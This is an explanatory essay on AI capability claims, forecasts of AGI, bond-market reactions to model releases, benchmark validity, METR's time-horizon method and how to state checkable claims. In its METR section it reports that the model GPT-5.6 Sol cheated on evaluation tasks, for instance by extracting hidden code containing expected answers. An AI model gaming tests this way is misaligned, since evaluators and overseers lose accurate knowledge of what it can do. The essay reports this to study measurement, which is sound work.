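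Experts' forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, asks some people for the probability of a milestone by a given year and others for the year in which it reaches a given probability. The first form tends to produce later dates. The choice of average also affects the reported date. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which concerns conscious AI and not AGI, 377 predictions from members of the public had a median of 2050 and a mean of 2118, because a few people named dates in the very distant future.

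A change in answers is more informative when the question stays the same. In mid-2022, before ChatGPT, the median expert in the AI Impacts survey gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In late 2023, the date was 2047. The 13-year shift came after the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which respondents could try themselves instead of relying on what OpenAI said. The survey cannot separate the effect of the models from the effect of the excitement around them.

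In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academic researchers. Of these, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. News reports often cited the figure as a rebuttal to the companies. It is hard to say now whether the majority was right, because both "current AI approaches" and "AGI" are ambiguous. The systems of late 2026 use far more reinforcement learning than those of early 2025, and also write and run code. A respondent could count this as more of the same approach or as a new one.

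Forecasting platforms allow a closer look at individual launches because users can update their predictions daily. One question on Metaculus asks when a single system will pass a demanding Turing test, show general robotic abilities and do well on a set of knowledge tests. In the July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi compared the median forecast before and after 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. The median moved earlier around 17 of them and later around 13. A fair coin tossed 30 times has almost a 30% chance of landing heads at least 17 times, so launches as a group did not reliably bring this forecast forward. Some evidently disappointed people who had expected more.

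François Chollet brought his forecast of AGI forward in late 2026, after Astra's launch. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), he said that progress had been twice as fast as he had predicted. He had helped to design ARC-AGI-3 and knew about the lower score in the standard harness. The Next Web reported that his foundation nevertheless declined to call Astra AGI, so a person can accept the evidence in an announcement without accepting its label.

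How much people revise their expectations depends on which evidence they look at. According to Pixel Magazine, Epoch AI's index of more than 50 benchmarks ranked Astra first among 267 models, while Artificial Analysis gave it the same score as its predecessor. Someone who followed only Artificial Analysis had little reason to change their expectations.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a larger change in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026). Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, and gives the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason. The dramatic headlines about the proofs of 2026 may also have influenced Patel, since people are not always right about what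 changed their minds. Still, anyone can check a proof without relying on the announcement, so progress in mathematics is a better reason to revise a forecast than an executive's opinion. That progress may not carry over to every other field.

### Forecasts that AI beat

In several documented cases, expectations of AI were much too low before an announcement. Critics of hype usually worry that announcements push expectations too high, but they are assuming that expectations were about right beforehand.

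In August 2021 the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI progress from professional forecasters. They expected the best score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, to rise to about 13% by June 2022 and just over 50% by 2025. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) reports that the best score in June 2022 was 50.3%, so it reached roughly that level about three years earlier than forecast.

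In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting political and economic events, how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The specialists put the probability at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Events with a probability of 8.6% happen about one time in twelve, so this result alone would not prove the specialists wrong. But the institute found that both groups underestimated AI progress across the olympiad and three language-model benchmarks. On average, superforecasters had given a probability of about 10% to what actually happened, and specialists about 25%.

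More recently, Astra's results took less than six months to overturn the ARC Prize Foundation's expectation that people would stay more efficient than machines at its games.

These forecasts named a test and a date, so anyone can see that they failed. Their failure doesn't show that forecasts of AGI are also too late, since an AI can do well on a test long before it has the broader ability that people associate with it. But it does change how one should judge an announcement. If a head teacher in early 2025 believed that no AI could solve olympiad problems, a loosely worded press release about "reasoning" might have given that teacher a more accurate view of AI's mathematical ability but a less accurate view of its reliability. An experiment on hype should therefore compare people's expectations with what the system can do, rather than count any increase as an error.

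Sceptical wording should be tested in the same way. A title such as "The Illusion of Thinking" may lower expectations more than the paper's experiments justify, just as "can reason" may raise them too far. Inie and colleagues compared product descriptions that used human-like terms with neutral ones, but the products were fictitious, so neither description could be more accurate than the other.

### What bond prices can show

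Investors have money at stake, so their trades may reveal more than their answers to a survey. Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bonds because these bonds have no direct connection to any AI company. A bond's yield is the annual return it offers at its current price. If investors expect AI to make everyone much richer, they have less reason to save for the future, and yields should rise. Yields should also rise if investors fear that AI will kill everyone, because savings would then be worthless. Greater uncertainty lowers yields because it gives people a reason to save.

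Average bond yields at some maturities fell by more than 0.1 percentage points around the 30 release dates and stayed lower for about six weeks. The releases were of models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In the 2025 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi had reported a similar fall using only releases from 2023 and 2024.

Many other things affect bonds, so the economists needed to know how often such a fall would occur by chance. In one test they replaced the release dates with random trading days from the same years, 5,000 times, and repeated the calculation. In another they kept the dates and slid the record of yields backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days. They also separated the releases by whether the Metaculus forecast had moved earlier or later. The table gives the probability of a result at least as extreme if releases had no connection with yields, corrected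 for the number of bonds they tested:

| Releases | Random dates, ±15 days | Random dates, ±30 days | Shifted yields, ±15 days | Shifted yields, ±30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Forecast moved earlier (17) | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Forecast moved later (13) | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence is fairly strong for releases that Metaculus users took as good news, measured over the shorter window, and weaker otherwise. The difference between the two groups of releases is not only a result of where the line between them was drawn. Over the shorter window, yields tended to fall more when a release brought the forecast forward more, with a rank correlation of 0.50 for ten-year Treasury bonds. This relationship was not reliable over the longer window.

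A few unusual weeks could distort a sample this small. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. The fall remained when the economists left out any single date, and when they accounted for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. Leaving out two or three dates never reversed the fall, though omitting some combinations made it statistically insignificant.

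It is harder to explain why yields fell. In the simplest economic model, the fall means that the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the annual probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Either seems an odd reaction to faster progress in AI. Other explanations are compatible with optimism about growth. AI may enrich people who save a large share of their income, which would raise demand for safe bonds, or it may improve the government's finances. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, published in the newsletter thetwocents, calculates that an extra 0.1 points of annual productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt, enough to lower yields by about 0.7 points if investors fully believed in it. The observed fall is about a seventh of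 that.

In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), the economist Daniel Björkegren found that yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of open models, which anyone can download. Faster progress alone would not explain this difference.

The prices are even weaker evidence about the effect of wording. Yields typically began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release, before the announcement had appeared, so its wording cannot explain why the fall began. Leaks and early access for outside testers might explain it. The list contains release dates, so it includes o1-preview and GPT-5 but not 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3 and its striking scores without releasing the model. Around releases, the share price of Nvidia, where one might expect hype to show up first, moved much as it did around random dates, and so did the S&P 500 index of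 large American companies. To find an effect of wording, economists would have to compare bold and modest announcements of similar results, and 30 releases are probably too few for that.

### Buyers, regulators and a new official name

The city whose emergency call centre Court and colleagues visited bought a text translation system with little but promotional material to go on. One local report said that fear of language barriers "may soon be a thing of the past" and that callers could now text instead of relying on interpreters. The centre's staff preferred voice calls, for which the city already provided interpreters, and used interpreters for about 4,000 of 670,000 calls in 2024. Press coverage did not list the system's 55 languages, which exclude some of the most common in the county. The system's stated purpose was to shorten response times, but nobody was measuring whether it did.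 The city lacked the evidence to check the claims, but it might have bought the same system after reading a more careful description.

US regulators have acted against companies that make false claims about AI, a practice known as "AI washing". In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000. It found that Delphia had advertised that it used AI to analyse its clients' data when it did not have the capability it described. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a case against DoNotPay, which sold a chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which said its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate,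 although independent testing had found it was only 53% accurate on general text.

In a more serious case, federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud in April 2025. They alleged that he had raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed purchases, when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere did so by hand. If the allegations are true, false claims about AI helped persuade people to invest, though the investors had also seen an app that appeared to work.

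All these cases concern statements that an investigator can check, such as whether a company used AI, ran a test or reached 98%. None depended on whether a model could "reason" or was AGI. A company accused over those words could choose a definition that its product satisfies, so the vaguest claims may carry the least legal risk. The cases also do not show how much the claims influenced people. To prove deception, the FTC has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their decision, but not how many would have decided differently.

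On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order did not change the legal definition, so a spam filter that counted as AI before the order still meets the definition but is now called "Super Intelligence". This is almost purely a change of wording, because the order made no system more capable.

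The order is not yet evidence that its new name for AI, "Super Intelligence", has changed anyone's expectations or any agency's decisions. AI companies signed voluntary commitments with the president on the same day, so even a survey from before and after the order could not separate the effect of the name from that of other news. The name may also make later surveys harder to interpret, because a person who says that superintelligence already exists might mean a machine that outperforms every human expert or the software that sorts mail at a federal agency. Pollsters could measure the effect of the name by describing the same system in every questionnaire but calling it "AI" in half of them and "Super Intelligence" in the other half.

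## How can a capability claim be stated so that others can check it?

US regulators could act against Workado because the company had claimed a specific number, 98% accuracy, that others could test. Outsiders can't test the claim "our model can reason" in the same way. To make such a claim checkable, a laboratory has to show that its test measures the ability claimed and report enough detail for others to repeat the test or dispute the conclusion.

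### Does the test measure what it names?

In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out how to defend a test of something that nobody can measure directly, such as a personality trait. Their term for what such a test needs, construct validity, is now common in research on AI benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) relays a framework by Wallach and colleagues that breaks the problem into four parts. For a mathematics test of reasoning, they might be:

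- **Background concept:** everything that different people mean by "reasoning".
- **Systematised concept:** the one meaning the laboratory chooses, such as solving problems that need several inferential steps.
- **Measurement instrument:** 100 new mathematics problems and a rule for marking them.
- **Measurements:** 80 correct answers.

Separating the definition of reasoning from the problems used to test it helps critics say exactly what they object to. Someone who thinks that reasoning requires responsibility, as Boghossian does, rejects the definition, so improving the problems will not satisfy them. A critic who accepts the definition but finds that 60 of the problems concern algebra is objecting to the test, which the laboratory can fix.

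In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well researchers justify their benchmarks. They started from 46,114 papers published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable language-model benchmark. Almost a fifth of these benchmarks concerned reasoning.

| What the researchers did | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
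|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared it with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Reported uncertainty or used statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions were of contested terms. Many researchers also chose questions because they were easy to obtain, which can distort results in ways that are hard to see. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, which uses numbers that suit an exam without calculators. A model's score on it doesn't predict how well the model would solve problems with larger numbers.

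The percentages are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some in recent launch announcements.

*The Benchmark Trap* concludes that many benchmarks are "largely useless, misleading" because they lack evidence of construct validity. Bean and colleagues give a milder and more convincing assessment of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which they call "generally valid" as a measure of performance on such problems. But GSM8K's designers said that the difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and they did not measure the two separately, so a model might fail because it misread the question. Bean and colleagues would also like a clearer account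 of how school mathematics relates to logical reasoning in general. GSM8K scores are therefore good evidence for claims about solving school mathematics problems but weak evidence for broader claims about reasoning.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that a chain of inferences can fail even if each study in it measures what it set out to measure. Suppose one study shows that a model passes medical exams, and another shows that doctors with better exam results make fewer mistakes. It doesn't follow that the model will make few mistakes with patients, because the second study established the link only for doctors.

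### Ten things a claim should state

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 730 reporting recommendations from 52 studies and found that they focus much more on disclosure than on how testers carry out their tests. Bean and colleagues' results suggest that both need attention, since describing a poor test fully does not improve it.

The list below combines formal proposals with the practice of two testing organisations, ARC Prize and METR. For example, METR (2026) states that it tested both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs each task six times and reports results at two levels of reliability.

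| Item | What to state | Proposal or practice |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, and whether customers can use it | METR |
| Harness | Tools, memory and settings | Zhang and colleagues |
| Tasks | What they cover and how testers chose them | Bean and colleagues |
| Human baseline | Who took part, how many, and under what conditions | STREAM (ChemBio) |
| Cost | The price or computation per task | ARC Prize |
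| Attempts | How many, and whether the score is an average or the best | METR |
| Success threshold | What counts as success, and how often the model must achieve it | METR |
| Uncertainty | The margin of error and the number of tasks | Bean and colleagues |
| Contamination | The checks made, and any tasks held back | Bean and colleagues |
| Conclusion | The claim that the result is meant to support | Salaudeen and colleagues |

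Most disputes over announcements since 2024 involved at least one missing or obscure item. Buyers of o3 got a different version from the one that achieved the famous scores, and readers of the Astra launch table could not tell that the models had run in different harnesses.

A laboratory can supply all ten items and still report an average that hides details of the model's performance. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing the result on every question. With that data, an outsider can recalculate the score, compare subjects, and see whether a model fails the same questions each time or different ones.

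### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is a well-known attempt to express an AI system's ability in a unit people understand. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in this human time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The model itself usually takes much less time.

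METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks. They have about five years' experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people finish a task in 30 minutes and two hours, the geometric mean is √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes. METR uses estimates for some tasks because it has no reliable measured times for them.

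METR next fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns task length into a probability of success:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *b* is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is 60 minutes and *b* is 1. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the predicted success rate is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻²), or about 88%. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the predicted rate is about 12%.

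The 80% horizon is the value of *t* at which the probability of success is 0.8. The odds of success are then 4 to 1, so log₂(60/*t*) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, and *t* is about 23 minutes. A model with the same 50% horizon but a slope of 0.5 would have an 80% horizon of only about 9 minutes, so someone who needs dependable results should ask for the 80% figure as well. With a slope of 1, the 99% horizon would be about two and a half minutes. METR doesn't report that figure because estimating it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate.

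A 50% chance of success is also an average over different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

#### The estimates of 2026

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
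| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The figures for Opus come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the one for Mythos Preview from The Decoder. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and Cotra, who now works at METR, called the forecast much too conservative. But Cotra does not take that figure literally, because the suite had too few hard tasks left to measure such a strong model precisely.

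METR published three figures for Sol, which differ in how they treat cheating, such as extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Someone writing a press release could have used only the largest and announced that Sol could do tasks that take a person more than six working weeks. Because METR published all three, readers can see that the scoring rule changes the result more than twentyfold.

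*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes how METR expanded its tests in November. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models continued to improve quickly on tasks where a computer can check success, but they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

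#### What critics found

The first weakness is that there is little data on long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, 31 of them took people eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, which is why METR considers estimates in that range unreliable.

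The measured times have problems too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, notes that METR's averages ignore people who tried a task and failed. If one contractor finishes in two hours and three never finish, METR records two hours, though most people would need longer. Accounting for failures raised models' horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people usually differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so 12 hours could become 5 or 28. The growth rate was much more robust, with the doubling time changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

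METR's curve also assumes that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with each doubling of the time a task takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with a more flexible curve, using 26 AI systems and the same 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly changed between two-minute and 30-minute tasks but rose almost steadily elsewhere. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its time horizon from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots alongside the horizons so that readers can see where the assumption fails.

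People most often misuse the time horizon by treating it as a measure of how much of a job AI can do. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR rejects that inference. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and goals that a computer can't score. Its human completion times are also for people new to a project, and someone who knows the project well would often be faster.

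*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from METR's results with those companies reported for their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The projections came from another index, not from METR's direct measurements, and the companies' tasks were different. The comparison is a good argument against using METR's chart to predict AI performance on office work, but it does not show that METR measured its own tasks badly.

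Outsiders could find some of these faults because METR publishes its analysis code and raw data. Fithian and ErnestScribbler could calculate something better without first persuading METR that it was wrong. Nobody could check the claim "PhD-level expert in anything" this way.

### Deciding what would count beforehand

A lab that chooses which results to report after seeing them can make an ordinary model look impressive. Suppose a new model is no better than the old one, and each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck. The chance that at least one test shows an improvement is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Naming the main test in advance removes most of this advantage, and reporting all 20 results lets readers judge for themselves.

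Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage applied the same principle to a much broader claim. At the end of 2024 they published ten tasks as the basis of a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. In shortened form, the tasks are:

1. Follow a new film and answer questions about its plot and characters.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies without obvious inventions.
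4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description.
7. Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize.
8. Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
10. Convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

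To pass, a system must complete eight of the tasks. Their variety makes the test hard to pass by training for one kind of problem, and the date prevents either side from postponing the verdict indefinitely. But a system that completed all seven tasks without a prize standard would still have to produce at least one work of the highest quality, which very few people ever do. That supports Forrester's complaint that the list partly tests for superintelligence.

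The tasks also differ in how easily people can agree on the result. A proof checker can settle the tenth task for any given proof, although the task requires success with proofs in general. No similar check can settle whether a novel is "worthy of a Pulitzer". It would help to have judges read entries without knowing which ones machines wrote, and to have a rule for what happens when the judges disagree. Both sides of a bet about "AGI" would then know whose judgment decided the result, though it would still depend partly on taste.

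### Plainer words

Measurements help only if the announcement describes them accurately. LaCroix and colleagues ask researchers and developers to prefer precise, literal descriptions, especially when people outside the field are likely to read them. They place particular responsibility on the most influential companies. Journalists can also choose accessible words that do not suggest abilities the system lacks.

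They draw on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that a scientific replacement for an everyday concept should be similar to the original, exact, fruitful and simple. He also wanted scientists to say which everyday sense they had in mind. "Solves problems that need several inferential steps" does fairly well as a replacement for "reasons". It is more exact, and researchers can build tests around it, though it is longer and leaves out the everyday idea of responding to reasons. "Writes text before answering" is even more exact but has little to do with whether the answers are good, which is what people want to know.

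LaCroix and colleagues point out that someone who introduces a technical meaning can also coin a new word for it. A new word has no everyday meaning for readers to confuse with the technical one, but they will need an explanation to understand it.

Companies have a commercial reason to resist such advice. LaCroix and colleagues cite research by Tully and colleagues, who found that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it and warned that efforts to demystify AI "may inadvertently reduce its appeal". Companies are therefore unlikely to keep using a voluntary vocabulary if it reduces sales. Buyers can apply some pressure by asking which test supports each word.

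### Rewriting "our model reasons at PhD level"

The sentence doesn't say which people with PhDs, which problems, or what "reasons" means. Here is a checkable version for an invented model, with invented results:

> Model X, in the version on sale since 1 October, correctly answered 216 of 300 new research-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology (72%, with a margin of error of 5 points). Independent scientists wrote 3,000 questions after the model's training ended, and an outside tester drew 100 per subject at random. The model had one attempt per question, with a code tool but no internet access, in a harness that anyone can download. Each question cost $0.80 on average. Sixty people with PhDs, recruited from 12 universities, each answered five of the questions in their own subject, with the same tools and up to an hour per question. They answered 183 correctly (61%). The company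 had decided in advance to claim an advantage only if the margin of error for the difference excluded zero. The tester searched the training data for close copies of the questions and found none. The company concludes that Model X answers questions of this kind more accurately than these scientists did under these conditions. It has not tested whether the model can plan or carry out research.

The difference is 11 percentage points. If all the answers are independent, its standard error is √(0.72 × 0.28/300 + 0.61 × 0.39/300), or about 3.8 points, so the advantage plausibly lies between 3.5 and 18.5 points. This range may need to be a little wider because each person answered five questions, and one person's answers may not be independent of each other.

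Results by subject could change how a chemist interprets the claim. Suppose the model answered 84 physics questions correctly and 66 in each of the other subjects, while the scientists answered 59 in physics, 60 in chemistry and 64 in biology. The model clearly leads in physics, by 25 points, but its 6-point lead in chemistry has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the test does not show that it beats chemists at chemistry. OpenAI's announcement of o1 did not include the figures needed for this comparison.

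The rewritten claim doesn't use the word "reasons". A company that wants to keep the word should add evidence for the sense it means. To test whether the model's answers are stable, it could reword every question five times and report how many the model answers correctly every time, much as Humanity's First Exam does with easier questions. To test whether the answers depend on the model's stated steps, it would have to alter the steps and see whether the answers change.

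### Where precision stops helping

When a test is precise and public, developers can also tailor their models to it. Bean and colleagues explain that once a benchmark is in wide use, developers keep the techniques that raise its scores, so their models gradually come to suit it even if nobody trains on the questions. Publishing the procedure for writing questions and drawing a new set each time reduces this problem but does not remove it, because developers can still concentrate on questions of that type.

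OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" three benchmarks, with 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (in the more favourable of two harnesses) and 100% on ExploitBench. Such scores are good evidence that a model can do those tasks, but they can't show how much better the next model is. They are also weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. If a model succeeds at 100 out of 100 randomly chosen tasks, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. To show a rate below 0.1%, a company would need about 3,000 such tasks without a failure.

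Keeping questions secret protects them from contamination, but outsiders must then trust the people who hold them. An independent tester helps, though its independence has limits. METR tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval of its report. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but also that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Testers can release old questions once they have replaced them, which at least lets others judge later whether those questions were fair.

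A company can make a claim that is easy to check but matters little. Tasks with a single correct answer are the easiest to score, so they attract more tests than their importance justifies. *Measurement Without Validity* cites a review of 84 papers in which 83% assessed technical performance, 30% assessed how systems work for people, and only 15% did both. In November 2026, Epoch AI instead gave six models real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's benchmark index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. One employer's tasks are a narrow sample, and its standard involves judgement. But a head teacher who wants help with marking would learn more from a similar trial on the school's own essays than from a precise score in mathematics.
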